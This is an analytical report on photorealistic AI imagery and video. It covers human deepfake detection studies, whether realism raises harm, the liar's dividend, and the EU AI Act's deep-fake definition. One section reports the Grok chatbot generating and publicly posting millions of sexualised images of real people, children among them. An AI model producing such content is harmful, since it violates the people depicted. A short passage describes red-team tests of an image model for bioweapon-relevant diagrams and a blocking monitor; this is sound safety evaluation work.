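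Animated stills look much safer in that comparison, but that may be because they were made with a weaker model, LTX Video, while the text-to-video clips were made with Google's Veo 3. There were also only six clips per technique, and five designers had picked the best of several attempts. People called 36% of the real clips and 57% of the fakes AI-generated, which is less than half of all clips and doesn't fit the general bias towards assuming clips were synthetic that the paper reports. People were mostly suspicious of nature footage, where they accepted only 48% of the real clips as real.

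A larger project suggests that animated stills can be very convincing. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, took the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had nine generators continue it. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from closed ones. They recognised 45.1% of the fakes from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. In 633 cases, all five reviewers took the fake for real. A person who wanted to spread a false report would probably also start from a real photograph of a real event.

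Results for everyday scenes fell between these extremes. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of subjects such as cooking, glaciers and cats, half of them made by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Overall accuracy was 62.5%. It was nearly the same for fakes (61.5%) as for real clips (63.5%), so participants did not favour either answer.

*DF26* (2026), subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, provides the clearest sign that fakes have become harder to spot. In each of 232 sessions, participants judged clips from DF26, a new collection, and from two similar collections. DF26 includes output from Grok, Kling, Veo 3 and Wan 2.6, according to a table in *TwinD* (2026). People caught 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in the other two collections. Their accuracy on real clips hardly differed, at 76.0% for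 DF26 and 75.5% and 72.8% for the others. Each participant judged all three collections in the same session, so differences in mood or skill can't explain the drop.

The subtitle goes too far, however. People judged 52.6% of the fake DF26 clips to be fake, compared with 24% of the real ones. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 0.8, against about 1.3 and 1.1 for the other two collections. Viewers were a good deal worse at telling real clips from fake ones in DF26, but they could still do it to some extent.

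The d′ values below make the experiments easier to compare by putting them on the same scale. Each value comes from average rates, except the one that Xue and colleagues report themselves. The rates for Kim and Kim's portraits come from a reanalysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

| Experiment | Material | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | d′ |
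|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Mixed media from before 2024 | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature clips | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday video | 62% | 37% | 0.7 |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs for disputes | 65% | 36% | 0.8 |
| *DF26* | New deepfake video | 53% | 24% | 0.8 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Images of people from 2024 | 76% | 26% | 1.3 |
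| Kim and Kim | Portraits from July 2025 | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |

The oldest material is at the top of the table and some fairly recent material is at the bottom, so the order doesn't follow progress in AI. The experiments differ in subject matter, participants, feedback and the quality of the real items. A rule that set its threshold at, say, 60% accuracy would need to specify all of these, or the same model could pass or fail depending on which test the developer chose.

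### Confidence

People might still protect themselves if they knew when they were likely to be wrong. The evidence is mixed. In Tan and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 30% when people were near the bottom of the confidence scale to 82% when they were certain. It also fell from 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers to 60.6% for the slowest. Longer viewing can still help when researchers set the viewing time at random, because people who choose their own viewing time probably spend longer on pictures that they can't work out.

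Xue and colleagues asked people to predict their own scores. The average prediction, 61.9%, was almost exactly right, but people ranked themselves about 13 places too high against 100 others. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

Luck probably explains part of that pattern, though the worst judges may also be the most overconfident. Each person saw only 18 clips. If everyone had had a 62% chance of getting any clip right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the actual figure of 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore probably unlucky as well as overconfident.

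When people were overconfident about a clip, they were more willing to share it if they had judged it real and less willing if they had judged it AI-generated. Xue and colleagues can't say whether overconfidence causes these differences. If it does, warnings aimed at people who already feel unsure would miss much of the problem, because overconfident people were also more likely to call clips real.

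### Training, expertise and second opinions

Training can help, but the gains are modest. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% when people had help such as training with feedback, support from AI, or versions of deepfakes with exaggerated flaws. The interval, 55.2% to 74.5%, is entirely above chance.

Training people to spot fakes may only make them more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier attempts. In one, by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Studies with ordinary online workers and with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, also found that trained participants caught more fakes but rejected more real faces. In another study, a written checklist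 without examples produced no significant improvement.

In one experiment, 32 US intelligence analysts judged 40 images before a 30-minute lesson on the flaws in AI images and another 40 after it. Half the analysts saw the two sets in reverse order, so that the researchers could compare scores on the same images with and without training. The researchers reported that scores rose 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on real photographs.

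The paper's own regression table instead implies an average gain of between 5 and 6 points. Accuracy on set A was 72% among analysts who saw it before the lesson and 78% among those who saw it afterwards. On set B it was 68% before and 73% after. The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on fakes and 3 on real photographs. This fits the paper's separate signal detection analysis, in which d′ rose by 0.36 and analysts became, if anything, slightly more inclined to answer "AI". The 9-point figure is a regression term that, with this design, measures how much easier set A was than set B.

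A gain of 5 or 6 points from a half-hour lesson is still worthwhile, and the analysts apparently didn't get worse at recognizing real photographs. But the researchers tested them straight afterwards, on images from 2024 generators with the kinds of flaw the lesson had just described. The result doesn't show how long the skill lasts or whether it works on images from newer models.

Before the lesson, analysts with no experience in digital forensics scored 62.7%, those with less than a year scored 74.5%, and those with more than a year scored 73.9%. After the lesson, those with no experience improved by 9.2 points and the most experienced by only 2.0, although each group had only about ten people.

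Another option is to combine several people's judgements. Suppose 11 people judge a video independently and the majority decides. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, as with the Seedance 2.0 clips, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than one person judging alone. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos and found that pooling them made the verdicts steadier but could not identify fakes that most people had missed.

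Software makes different mistakes from people. Tan and colleagues tested four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their 1,400 images. The models never misclassified a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Newer models do better, at least on easy material. The reanalysis of Kim and Kim's portraits found that the best ones had overtaken young adults. But when Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of circulating a video on social media, the share of fakes that specially trained detectors caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

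### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments differ from ordinary life in ways that push the results in opposite directions. Hand-picked fakes are harder to spot than a generator's usual output, so studies that use them understate how well viewers would detect a random AI picture. Such fakes are suitable for studying forgery, but unselected images are better for judging what a label on every AI image would achieve.

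People are probably better at spotting fakes when they are asked to look for them. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people and found that they searched for flaws when they knew AI might be involved. Cooke and colleagues imitated a social media feed but still had to ask participants about every item.

The equal mix of real and fake items matters too. Suppose 5 in every 100 pictures in a feed are fake, and viewers make errors at the same rates as the participants in Tan and colleagues' study. They would correctly suspect about 3 of the 5 fakes but also suspect 34 of the 95 real pictures, so more than nine in ten of their suspicions would be wrong. In practice, people would probably become less suspicious when fakes are rare, and so miss more of them.

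Suspicion of real material is harmful in its own right. Tan and colleagues' participants rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, which could mean that an honest customer loses a refund. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that some viewers thought an unaltered video had been digitally altered. In *seeing is not believing*, a study of 100 people, those who first watched clearly labelled AI clips reported more doubt about the real clips that followed, and less confidence in their judgement, than those who watched only real footage without labels. This is awkward for labelling rules, but the study can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the AI clips.

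Participants in these experiments had little to judge by except the image or clip. Online, people can also look at who posted it, read the comments and search for other reports. But a caption can also make a poor fake more believable. Sometimes the only reliable check is a physical one. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until it had inspected the bridge. Kamali and colleagues report that the stoppage delayed 32 services.

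## Does a more realistic fake do more harm?

A more realistic fake can do more harm when the harm depends on people believing it. How much more is uncertain, because experiments comparing fake videos with similar written lies have found anything from no difference to a substantial one. When the harm doesn't depend on people being deceived, realism usually matters less than who a picture shows, what it shows them doing and whether they agreed to it.

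The detection experiments alone can't show whether a more realistic fake does more harm. A voter may believe the video of the senator and the envelope is real and not care, or may recognise it as fake and still trust the senator less. Researchers therefore have to measure belief and attitudes separately.

### The same lie in video, audio and text

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether a political lie is more believable on video. They made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and ran two experiments in autumn 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. According to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU, participants in the first experiment saw an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about candidates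 for the Democratic presidential nomination. For some, the researchers added an invented scandal about one candidate, Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw a campaign attack advert or nothing extra.

The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video also made people feel slightly worse about Warren than the audio and text did, but neither that difference nor the one between the video and the attack advert was statistically significant. The format made no measurable difference, though a lie that four in ten people believe is harmful in any format. A current generator might do better than this older deepfake, because any visible flaws in it may have cancelled out whatever advantage video has over text.

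In the second experiment, the same people looked for deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% identified a short fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. The clips also differed in quality and setting, so the difference in subject matter may not explain the whole gap. Lucas concluded that the more controversial an event is, the less credible a deepfake of it becomes, which limits its power to cause a scandal.

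About 60% of the photorealistic images that Peng and colleagues collected showed surreal combinations, so most would fail as evidence however well the generator rendered them. By their reported rates, only about one in twenty showed the recognisable face of a politician or celebrity. They nevertheless rate the potential for misinformation as very high, because the images look like professional news photographs and people can repost them out of context. That worry is reasonable for the minority of images that are plausible.

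The Clinton clip was easy to believe, but few voters would abandon a candidate over a remark about tax. A fake resignation would have mattered a great deal if people had believed it, but hardly anyone did. The most harmful political fakes are probably between the two, believable and serious enough to matter, like the one of the senator taking an envelope of cash.

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem of flawed fakes by using genuine clips. The researchers chose 48 political adverts and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19, and recruited 7,609 Americans. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or got nothing. Those who watched or read a message then rated whether the events in it had happened, for example whether Bernie Sanders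 had said that public college should be free. Everyone rated how far they agreed with the message.

Video raised belief by 0.26 standard deviations over text in the first study and 0.28 in the second, but it raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 60% of text readers would have believed the message less than the average video viewer did, and 53% or 54% would have agreed with it less. Across all 72 messages, the largest estimated effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest on belief.

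These results suggest that even a perfect fake would be only slightly more persuasive than a written account. But this applies better to arguments than to accusations. Someone can believe that Sanders made a speech about tuition and still oppose free tuition. If a fake video showed him taking a bribe, most of the harm would come from viewers believing it happened. For fabricated scandals, the larger effect on belief is therefore more relevant than the effect on persuasion.

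Dan's more recent experiment, reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), suggests that more realistic fakes do more harm. It had 2,085 participants and used several messages. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to reputations, while text-only fakes did not. The Warren experiment conflicts with this result, but it dates from 2020 and all its fakes were about one well-known candidate, so it isn't strong enough to set Dan's result aside.

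In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, suggests that a video in a news feed may catch people's attention where text would not. These experiments miss that effect because participants had to look at whatever the researchers gave them. A fake video that persuades each viewer no better than a written lie could still do more harm by reaching more people.

All of this evidence compares one medium with another. Someone setting a realism threshold would want to compare a polished fake with a clumsy version of the same fake, or the photorealistic senator with the cartoon. Video is more lifelike than a transcript, but it also differs in pace, emotion and sound. The experiments suggest that video is modestly better at making people believe that something happened, but they don't show that belief keeps rising as the rendering improves.

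### Crude edits and false captions

People can also mislead with very little technology. In May 2019, somebody slowed a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, so that her speech sounded slurred, and the altered version drew millions of views on Facebook. Researchers call this kind of basic edit a cheapfake. Nieman Lab, discussing an early version of the Warren study, gave the even simpler example of a made-up quotation pasted onto someone's photograph.

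*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann et al., 2025) cites research from 2021 and 2023 suggesting that most visual disinformation in public circulation needed no advanced technology such as AI. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly concluded, after examining 78 political deepfakes, that cheap fakes were far more common. Generators have become much cheaper and better since 2023, however, and a count of fakes is weak evidence of how many people each one deceived.

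Genuine footage with a false caption is an awkward case for any realism threshold. A photograph of a flood from last decade, reposted as a picture of this morning's, is photorealistic, but no restriction on generators could have stopped it because no generator was involved. A platform label for AI content wouldn't apply either, and its absence might even reassure people.

Quality still matters. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) describe it as a near miss, largely because the video was too poor to fool many people. A better one might have led to deaths. Cheapfakes and false captions work when suitable footage already exists, and there was none of Zelensky surrendering. Realistic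 generation matters most when a liar needs footage of an event that never happened and has nothing similar to edit.

### Fakes that work despite a warning

A common response to realistic fakes is to label them, on the assumption that people will disregard what they know to be false. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this assumption in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

The first two used a 60-second video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit to taking a bribe while secretly being filmed in a bar. The researchers made a genuine version with an actor, a deepfake with another actor's face, and a control version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Some participants read a specific warning beforehand that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Participants then rated Carter's guilt from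 −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

In the first experiment, people who had read the specific warning before watching the deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the control version. In the second, the average rating for the deepfake was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with the specific one, while the control averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed much, but not all, of the video's influence. The third experiment, which used a new AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, produced a similar pattern.

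Some participants didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. Across the three experiments, 129 people who had read a warning and watched a deepfake said they thought the video was fake. About half of them still cited it as a reason for judging the person guilty.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, since they were judging a fictional person in a video that was fake within the fiction. Carter doesn't exist outside the clip, so participants had little other information to use. Voters usually know something about a real senator, and that knowledge might make a warning more effective, or less effective for people who already dislike the senator.

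The experiments also test realism indirectly. The genuine videos followed the same scripts as the deepfakes, and some participants read a false warning that the genuine videos were deepfakes. Those videos can stand in for flawless deepfakes. The table gives the share of people who judged the person guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

| Experiment and warning | Deepfake | Genuine video |
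|---|---|---|
| Bribe, no warning | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Bribe, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Bribe, specific warning about this video | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| Burger, no warning | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Burger, specific warning about this video | 56.0% | 78.9% |

Without a warning, the deepfakes worked about as well as the genuine videos. After the specific warning, 74% of people in the two experiments combined still relied on the genuine video, compared with 52% for the deepfake. Extra realism seems to have mattered little until people had a reason to doubt the video. This is consistent with the reasons people gave for recognising a deepfake after the specific warning. Most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and fewer than half mentioned the warning.

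Clark and Lewandowsky didn't set out to test this comparison, and the groups were small. Average guilt ratings for the genuine and fake videos differed significantly overall for the bribe but not for the burger. Still, if the pattern holds, labels will become less effective as fakes lose their visible flaws. That would be a good argument for stronger safeguards on the most realistic output and against relying on labels there.

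The general warning lowered the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, but it also lowered the rating for the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49. It didn't make people any more likely to say that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings because they may spread doubt about all video. They also suggest that regulators consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes, since a labelled deepfake still has some influence on viewers.

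Other studies also found that corrections help only partly. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the reputational damage from fake scandal videos. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake vids degrade political reputations even when viewers know they're fake*, describes an experiment by communication researcher Michael Hameleers in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not undo all the harm. Giving viewers more reasons for doubt may not help. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* examined a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and attacks on the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better.

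### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes can also do harm by making genuine recordings easier to deny. A senator filmed taking a bribe can now call the video a deepfake, and only has to persuade people that someone could have faked it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend, as Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* explains.

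An early experiment with a deepfake of Barack Obama shows how the necessary doubt might arise. In the original BuzzFeed video, a fake Obama insults Trump before the film reveals the trick. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here these deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* reports that the researchers showed some people versions without the reveal. These people were no more likely than those who saw the full video to believe that Obama had insulted Trump, but they were much more likely to be unsure.

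Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can benefit from this uncertainty. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, using real scandals in which four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. All five presented the scandals as text, and two also used video.

Some participants then read an invented response from the politician, while others read none. One response stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. Another blamed political opponents and encouraged supporters to rally round. Both falsely dismissed the scandal as misinformation, or as a deepfake if the participant had watched a video.

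Both lies worked against written reports. In the two experiments with video, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations after a written report, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read a scandal with no response said they wouldn't support the politician. That figure fell to between 32% and 34% after either lie.

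The lies mostly failed against video. The appeal to uncertainty had no measurable effect in either experiment. The attack on opponents had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which may have made the claim more believable. The second experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger, so Schiff and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

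The dividend doesn't seem to depend entirely on changing what people believe. The lies raised support without consistently reducing belief in the scandal, and they generally left trust in the media unchanged. Some supporters may have known the story was true and liked the politician for fighting back, and better detection tools would do little about that.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, argue that it is too early to treat video as safe from false denials. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation of drunkenness. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership higher after the deepfake claim (4.39 out of 7 for one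 politician and 4.07 for the other) than after the apology (2.97 and 3.01).

That is a big difference, but an apology confirms the allegation, so confessing may account for much of the gap. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The researchers attribute only about a sixth of the gap to people thinking the video was manipulated. The sample was also small, and most participants were students who didn't know the politicians.

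However, the lie did make people more suspicious of genuine footage, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. People were fairly ready to doubt a genuine video even without the lie. After one of the apologies, which amounted to admitting the clip was real, their average answer to whether someone had manipulated it was still close to "undecided".

Sometimes people reject genuine footage without prompting from a politician. In the second experiment by Barari and colleagues, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed a real leaked recording of Obama was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Realistic fakes give people a respectable reason to reject real footage that doesn't suit their politics, though they didn't create this partisanship.

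The liar's dividend can have serious consequences. Schiff and colleagues cite the case of Gabon, where an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup. Of the harms in this section, the liar's dividend is the most closely connected with realism in general. Even a harmless video of an imaginary market could contribute to it, if the video were perfectly realistic, by showing people what generators can do. But a threshold on one company's model would barely change what the public thinks is possible, and the dividend is still larger for written reports than for video, though people could always fake written reports without AI.

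### Harm when everyone knows

Suppose somebody posts a sexual image of a colleague with a large caption saying that AI made it. Nobody who sees the post believes that the colleague took part, but the image can still humiliate the colleague and may change how people at work treat them. A label can't prevent this harm because the harm doesn't depend on anyone being deceived.

For *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Kugler and Pace surveyed American adults about such cases. Respondents judged pornographic deepfakes made without consent to be extremely harmful, and labelling the videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. A label did make non-pornographic deepfakes seem substantially less wrong. Surveys of the public can't measure what victims suffer, but people evidently see two separate wrongs here: misleading the audience, which a label can largely fix, and using someone's body or face without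 their consent.

The second wrong occurred on an enormous scale at the end of 2025, when users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users needed only a picture and a few words to have Grok undress people, including children, or put them in sexual positions. Grok often posted the results publicly from its own account.

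The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that 65% of Grok's images, or about three million, sexualised men, women or children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, that estimate covered 11 days and included 23,000 images of children. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January.

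A smaller sample gives similar proportions. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025), a report for AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. That is roughly 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%, although minimal clothing isn't quite the same as sexualised imagery.

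These figures are counts of images, not victims. Engadget notes that the Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't look at users' prompts, so its estimate includes both edited photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. The Center also used an AI tool to decide which images were sexualised. The number of real people affected must still be very large.

Deception contributed little to the harm. When Grok's account posted an image, viewers could already tell from the account name that AI had made it, so a more prominent label would have added almost nothing. A hidden watermark might have helped investigators trace copies, but it would not have protected the person in the picture.

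Realism may still have made the harm worse. A lifelike nude probably feels more like actual exposure than a drawing does, and someone can copy it to another site where nothing identifies it as AI. It is also more useful for blackmail. These are good reasons to take photorealistic sexual images especially seriously, but the Grok counts don't compare them with drawings, so they can't show how much realism added to the harm.

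A rule against photorealistic sexual images of real people without their consent would have covered most of what caused the outcry. Realism is the least important part of that rule. If the rule didn't require photorealism, it would also cover a sexual cartoon of a colleague, which many people would think an improvement. But if it kept photorealism and dropped the conditions about sexual content and consent, it would ban people from generating pictures of themselves in front of the Eiffel Tower.

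xAI's first restriction followed neither realism nor consent. On 9 January it limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which, as Engadget pointed out, turned the problem into a premium feature. Five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people digitally, a rule about content and likeness. Problems remained in June, when IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok still hosted explicit material. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of those it already had.

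Harassment doesn't have to be sexual or realistic. If pupils pass round a cartoon of a classmate as a pig, the classmate only has to be recognisable. Peng and colleagues describe a photorealistic image of Donald Trump and Queen Elizabeth II kissing. The scene is absurd, and some people would find it degrading without believing it.

Caricature is also a normal part of politics, so a rule against every degrading likeness would be far too broad. A cartoonist who draws the senator as a pig is commenting on someone in power, while the pupils are tormenting someone who has none. The two drawings could be equally crude and recognisable, so whoever applies the rule has to distinguish them by target and purpose rather than by realism or likeness.

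### Diagrams that are dangerous because they are accurate

Some images are harmful because the information in them is accurate. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts to test whether the model would produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biological toxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and judged a limited number of them accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks.

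OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for managing severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI saw no evidence that the image model posed a meaningful risk of cyberattacks or self-improvement, because the model can't write and run code. For biology, it set its safeguards as if the model had high capability. It adapted its biological-risk policy for images and applied it to all user inputs and model outputs. A monitoring model blocks images that break the policy. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category and found that it performed comparably to similar systems for text. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for repeated misuse, and OpenAI can suspend the accounts involved.

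This danger comes from functional realism, the information that an image conveys, and has almost nothing to do with photorealism. The diagram deceives no one when it works. A misleading diagram would be safer, since the novice would follow it and fail.

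## Where does the law draw lines by how real something looks?

Laws on AI labels, intimate images, child abuse imagery, banknotes and toy guns all draw lines by how real something looks. They almost always also consider who or what an item shows and what people do with it. Lawmakers have defined realism by fixed measurements only for physical objects such as banknotes and imitation guns.

### The EU's definition of a deep fake

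The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has generated or altered. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must give someone the false impression that it is authentic or truthful. Since 2 August 2026, people and organisations that make deep fakes professionally have had to disclose that the content is artificial.

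The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the duty to label deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Someone who makes deepfakes privately and posts them on social media doesn't have to label them, unless they regularly earn money that way. A hobbyist can therefore post a perfect fake of a senator taking an envelope of cash without labelling it, while a company that uses AI to tidy up an advert has to check whether the duty applies.

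Realism affects only the label that people see or hear. Companies that supply generators have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in synthetic images, video, audio and text, whether or not the output looks real. Standard editing is one of the exceptions. A newspaper's AI-generated cartoon of the senator would need the machine-readable mark but no visible label.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) break the definition into four criteria, and content has to meet all of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

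- **Resemblance:** the content is highly similar to its subject, though not necessarily identical. The deployer judges this by an objective comparison, which includes distinctive features.
- **Existing:** the subject exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed.
- **Persons, objects, places, entities or events:** this covers nearly anything a picture could show. "Entities" means animals and other living things.
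- **False appearance:** the content could mislead someone about whether it is authentic or truthful.

Under this reading, the word "existing" excludes surprisingly little. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) noted that under an earlier draft, a realistic picture of an invented but natural-looking person would count as a deep fake. That makes the resemblance criterion hard to apply, since a deployer can't compare an invented face with an original. For invented subjects, the Commission has in effect replaced that criterion with a test of whether the subject looks like it could exist.

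Under the guidelines, a highly photorealistic image or video is more likely to be a deep fake, because it probably resembles existing subjects, but "photorealism alone is not determinative". The deployer must still consider whether the content could mislead people in the setting where they will see it. The draft that the European Commission (2026) put out for consultation in May contained neither statement.

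### Context and audience

The Commission says that AI-made backgrounds and special effects in films are unlikely to count as deep fakes, because cinema audiences don't expect them to be authentic. A fully AI-generated actor, a digital copy of a dead actor or a false depiction of an event in a documentary probably does count. Artistic or satirical works that contain deep fakes apparently face lighter disclosure requirements, but they aren't exempt.

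The Commission wants deployers to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, not just an average viewer. They should pay particular attention to children, elderly people and others who know less about AI, because these groups may be easier to mislead. Content can be a deep fake even if it would fool only that part of the audience. There is some evidence for the concern about age, since Kim and Kim found that older people were worse at spotting AI portraits, especially on phones. Deployers don't have to predict every later repost, so a company that shows a video only in its staff newsletter can judge the video by how its staff would see it.

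Almost any photorealistic picture of a plausible scene will fool somebody in an audience of millions. For content aimed at the general public, photorealism may therefore come close to deciding whether the law applies. Context will matter most when the audience is small or the setting is clearly fictional.

The Commission's examples show how the criteria work together. The Commission gives reasons for only some of the examples, so the last column below is partly inference.

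| Example | Deep fake? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes | Staff would think the executive had recorded it |
| An altered image of two real footballers outside a stadium-like building | Yes | It shows real people in a plausible scene |
| A product picture that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | It misleads buyers about the product |
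| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | Sphinxes don't exist |
| Mice arguing about cheese in an advert | No | Mice can't talk |
| A cartoon of an existing image of a historical event | No | Nobody would take it for a record of the event |
| AI voices for fictional characters in an audiobook | No | Listeners aren't deceived about who is narrating |
| A real car against an AI-generated background | No, if buyers aren't misled about the car | The background isn't what the advert is selling |

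Suppose the chief executive wrote every word and approved the video. The message may be truthful, but the video isn't authentic, because the executive never said those words on camera. The definition requires a false appearance of either authenticity or truthfulness, so the video still counts as a deep fake. The law firm Reed Smith points out that consent doesn't affect whether something is a deep fake under this rule. The harmless video therefore needs a label, though a brief notice is a small burden.

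Between May and July, the Commission narrowed its exclusion for scenes that defy the laws of nature, such as the sphinx. These scenes now fall outside the rule only if they also "have no potential to mislead". A lifelike video of a preacher levitating could therefore fall under the rule if some followers would believe it.

The Pope on a skateboard, which Peng and colleagues found among their AI images, is a closer case. The scene is unlikely but possible, so a photorealistic version would probably need a label if a professional published it. The image of the six-fingered senator would probably need one too, since the likeness doesn't have to be perfect and some viewers would miss the extra finger.

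### Is the EU's reading too broad?

Retailers and broadcasters objected strongly to the draft. In its letter *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), the retailers' association EuroCommerce complained that the draft could cover an AI-generated living room used to display a sofa. It asked the Commission to limit the duty to content with a real risk of deception. It also cited a glossary from the Act's preparation, which described deep fakes as material that makes someone appear to do or say something they didn't.

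Broadcasters made a related argument about the text in egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* (2026), saying that the Commission had turned "existing" into "realistic" and had judged content by the most easily misled viewer. The European Broadcasting Union warned in *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that people would stop noticing labels if they were everywhere. The letters cite no research on this, although the broadcasters note that the draft acknowledged the risk. Both groups have a commercial interest in fewer labels.

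Interface, a think tank without that interest, raised a similar problem. Its *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) observes that harmless content gets the same label as a misleading deepfake, and that a label does not show whether the content is accurate.

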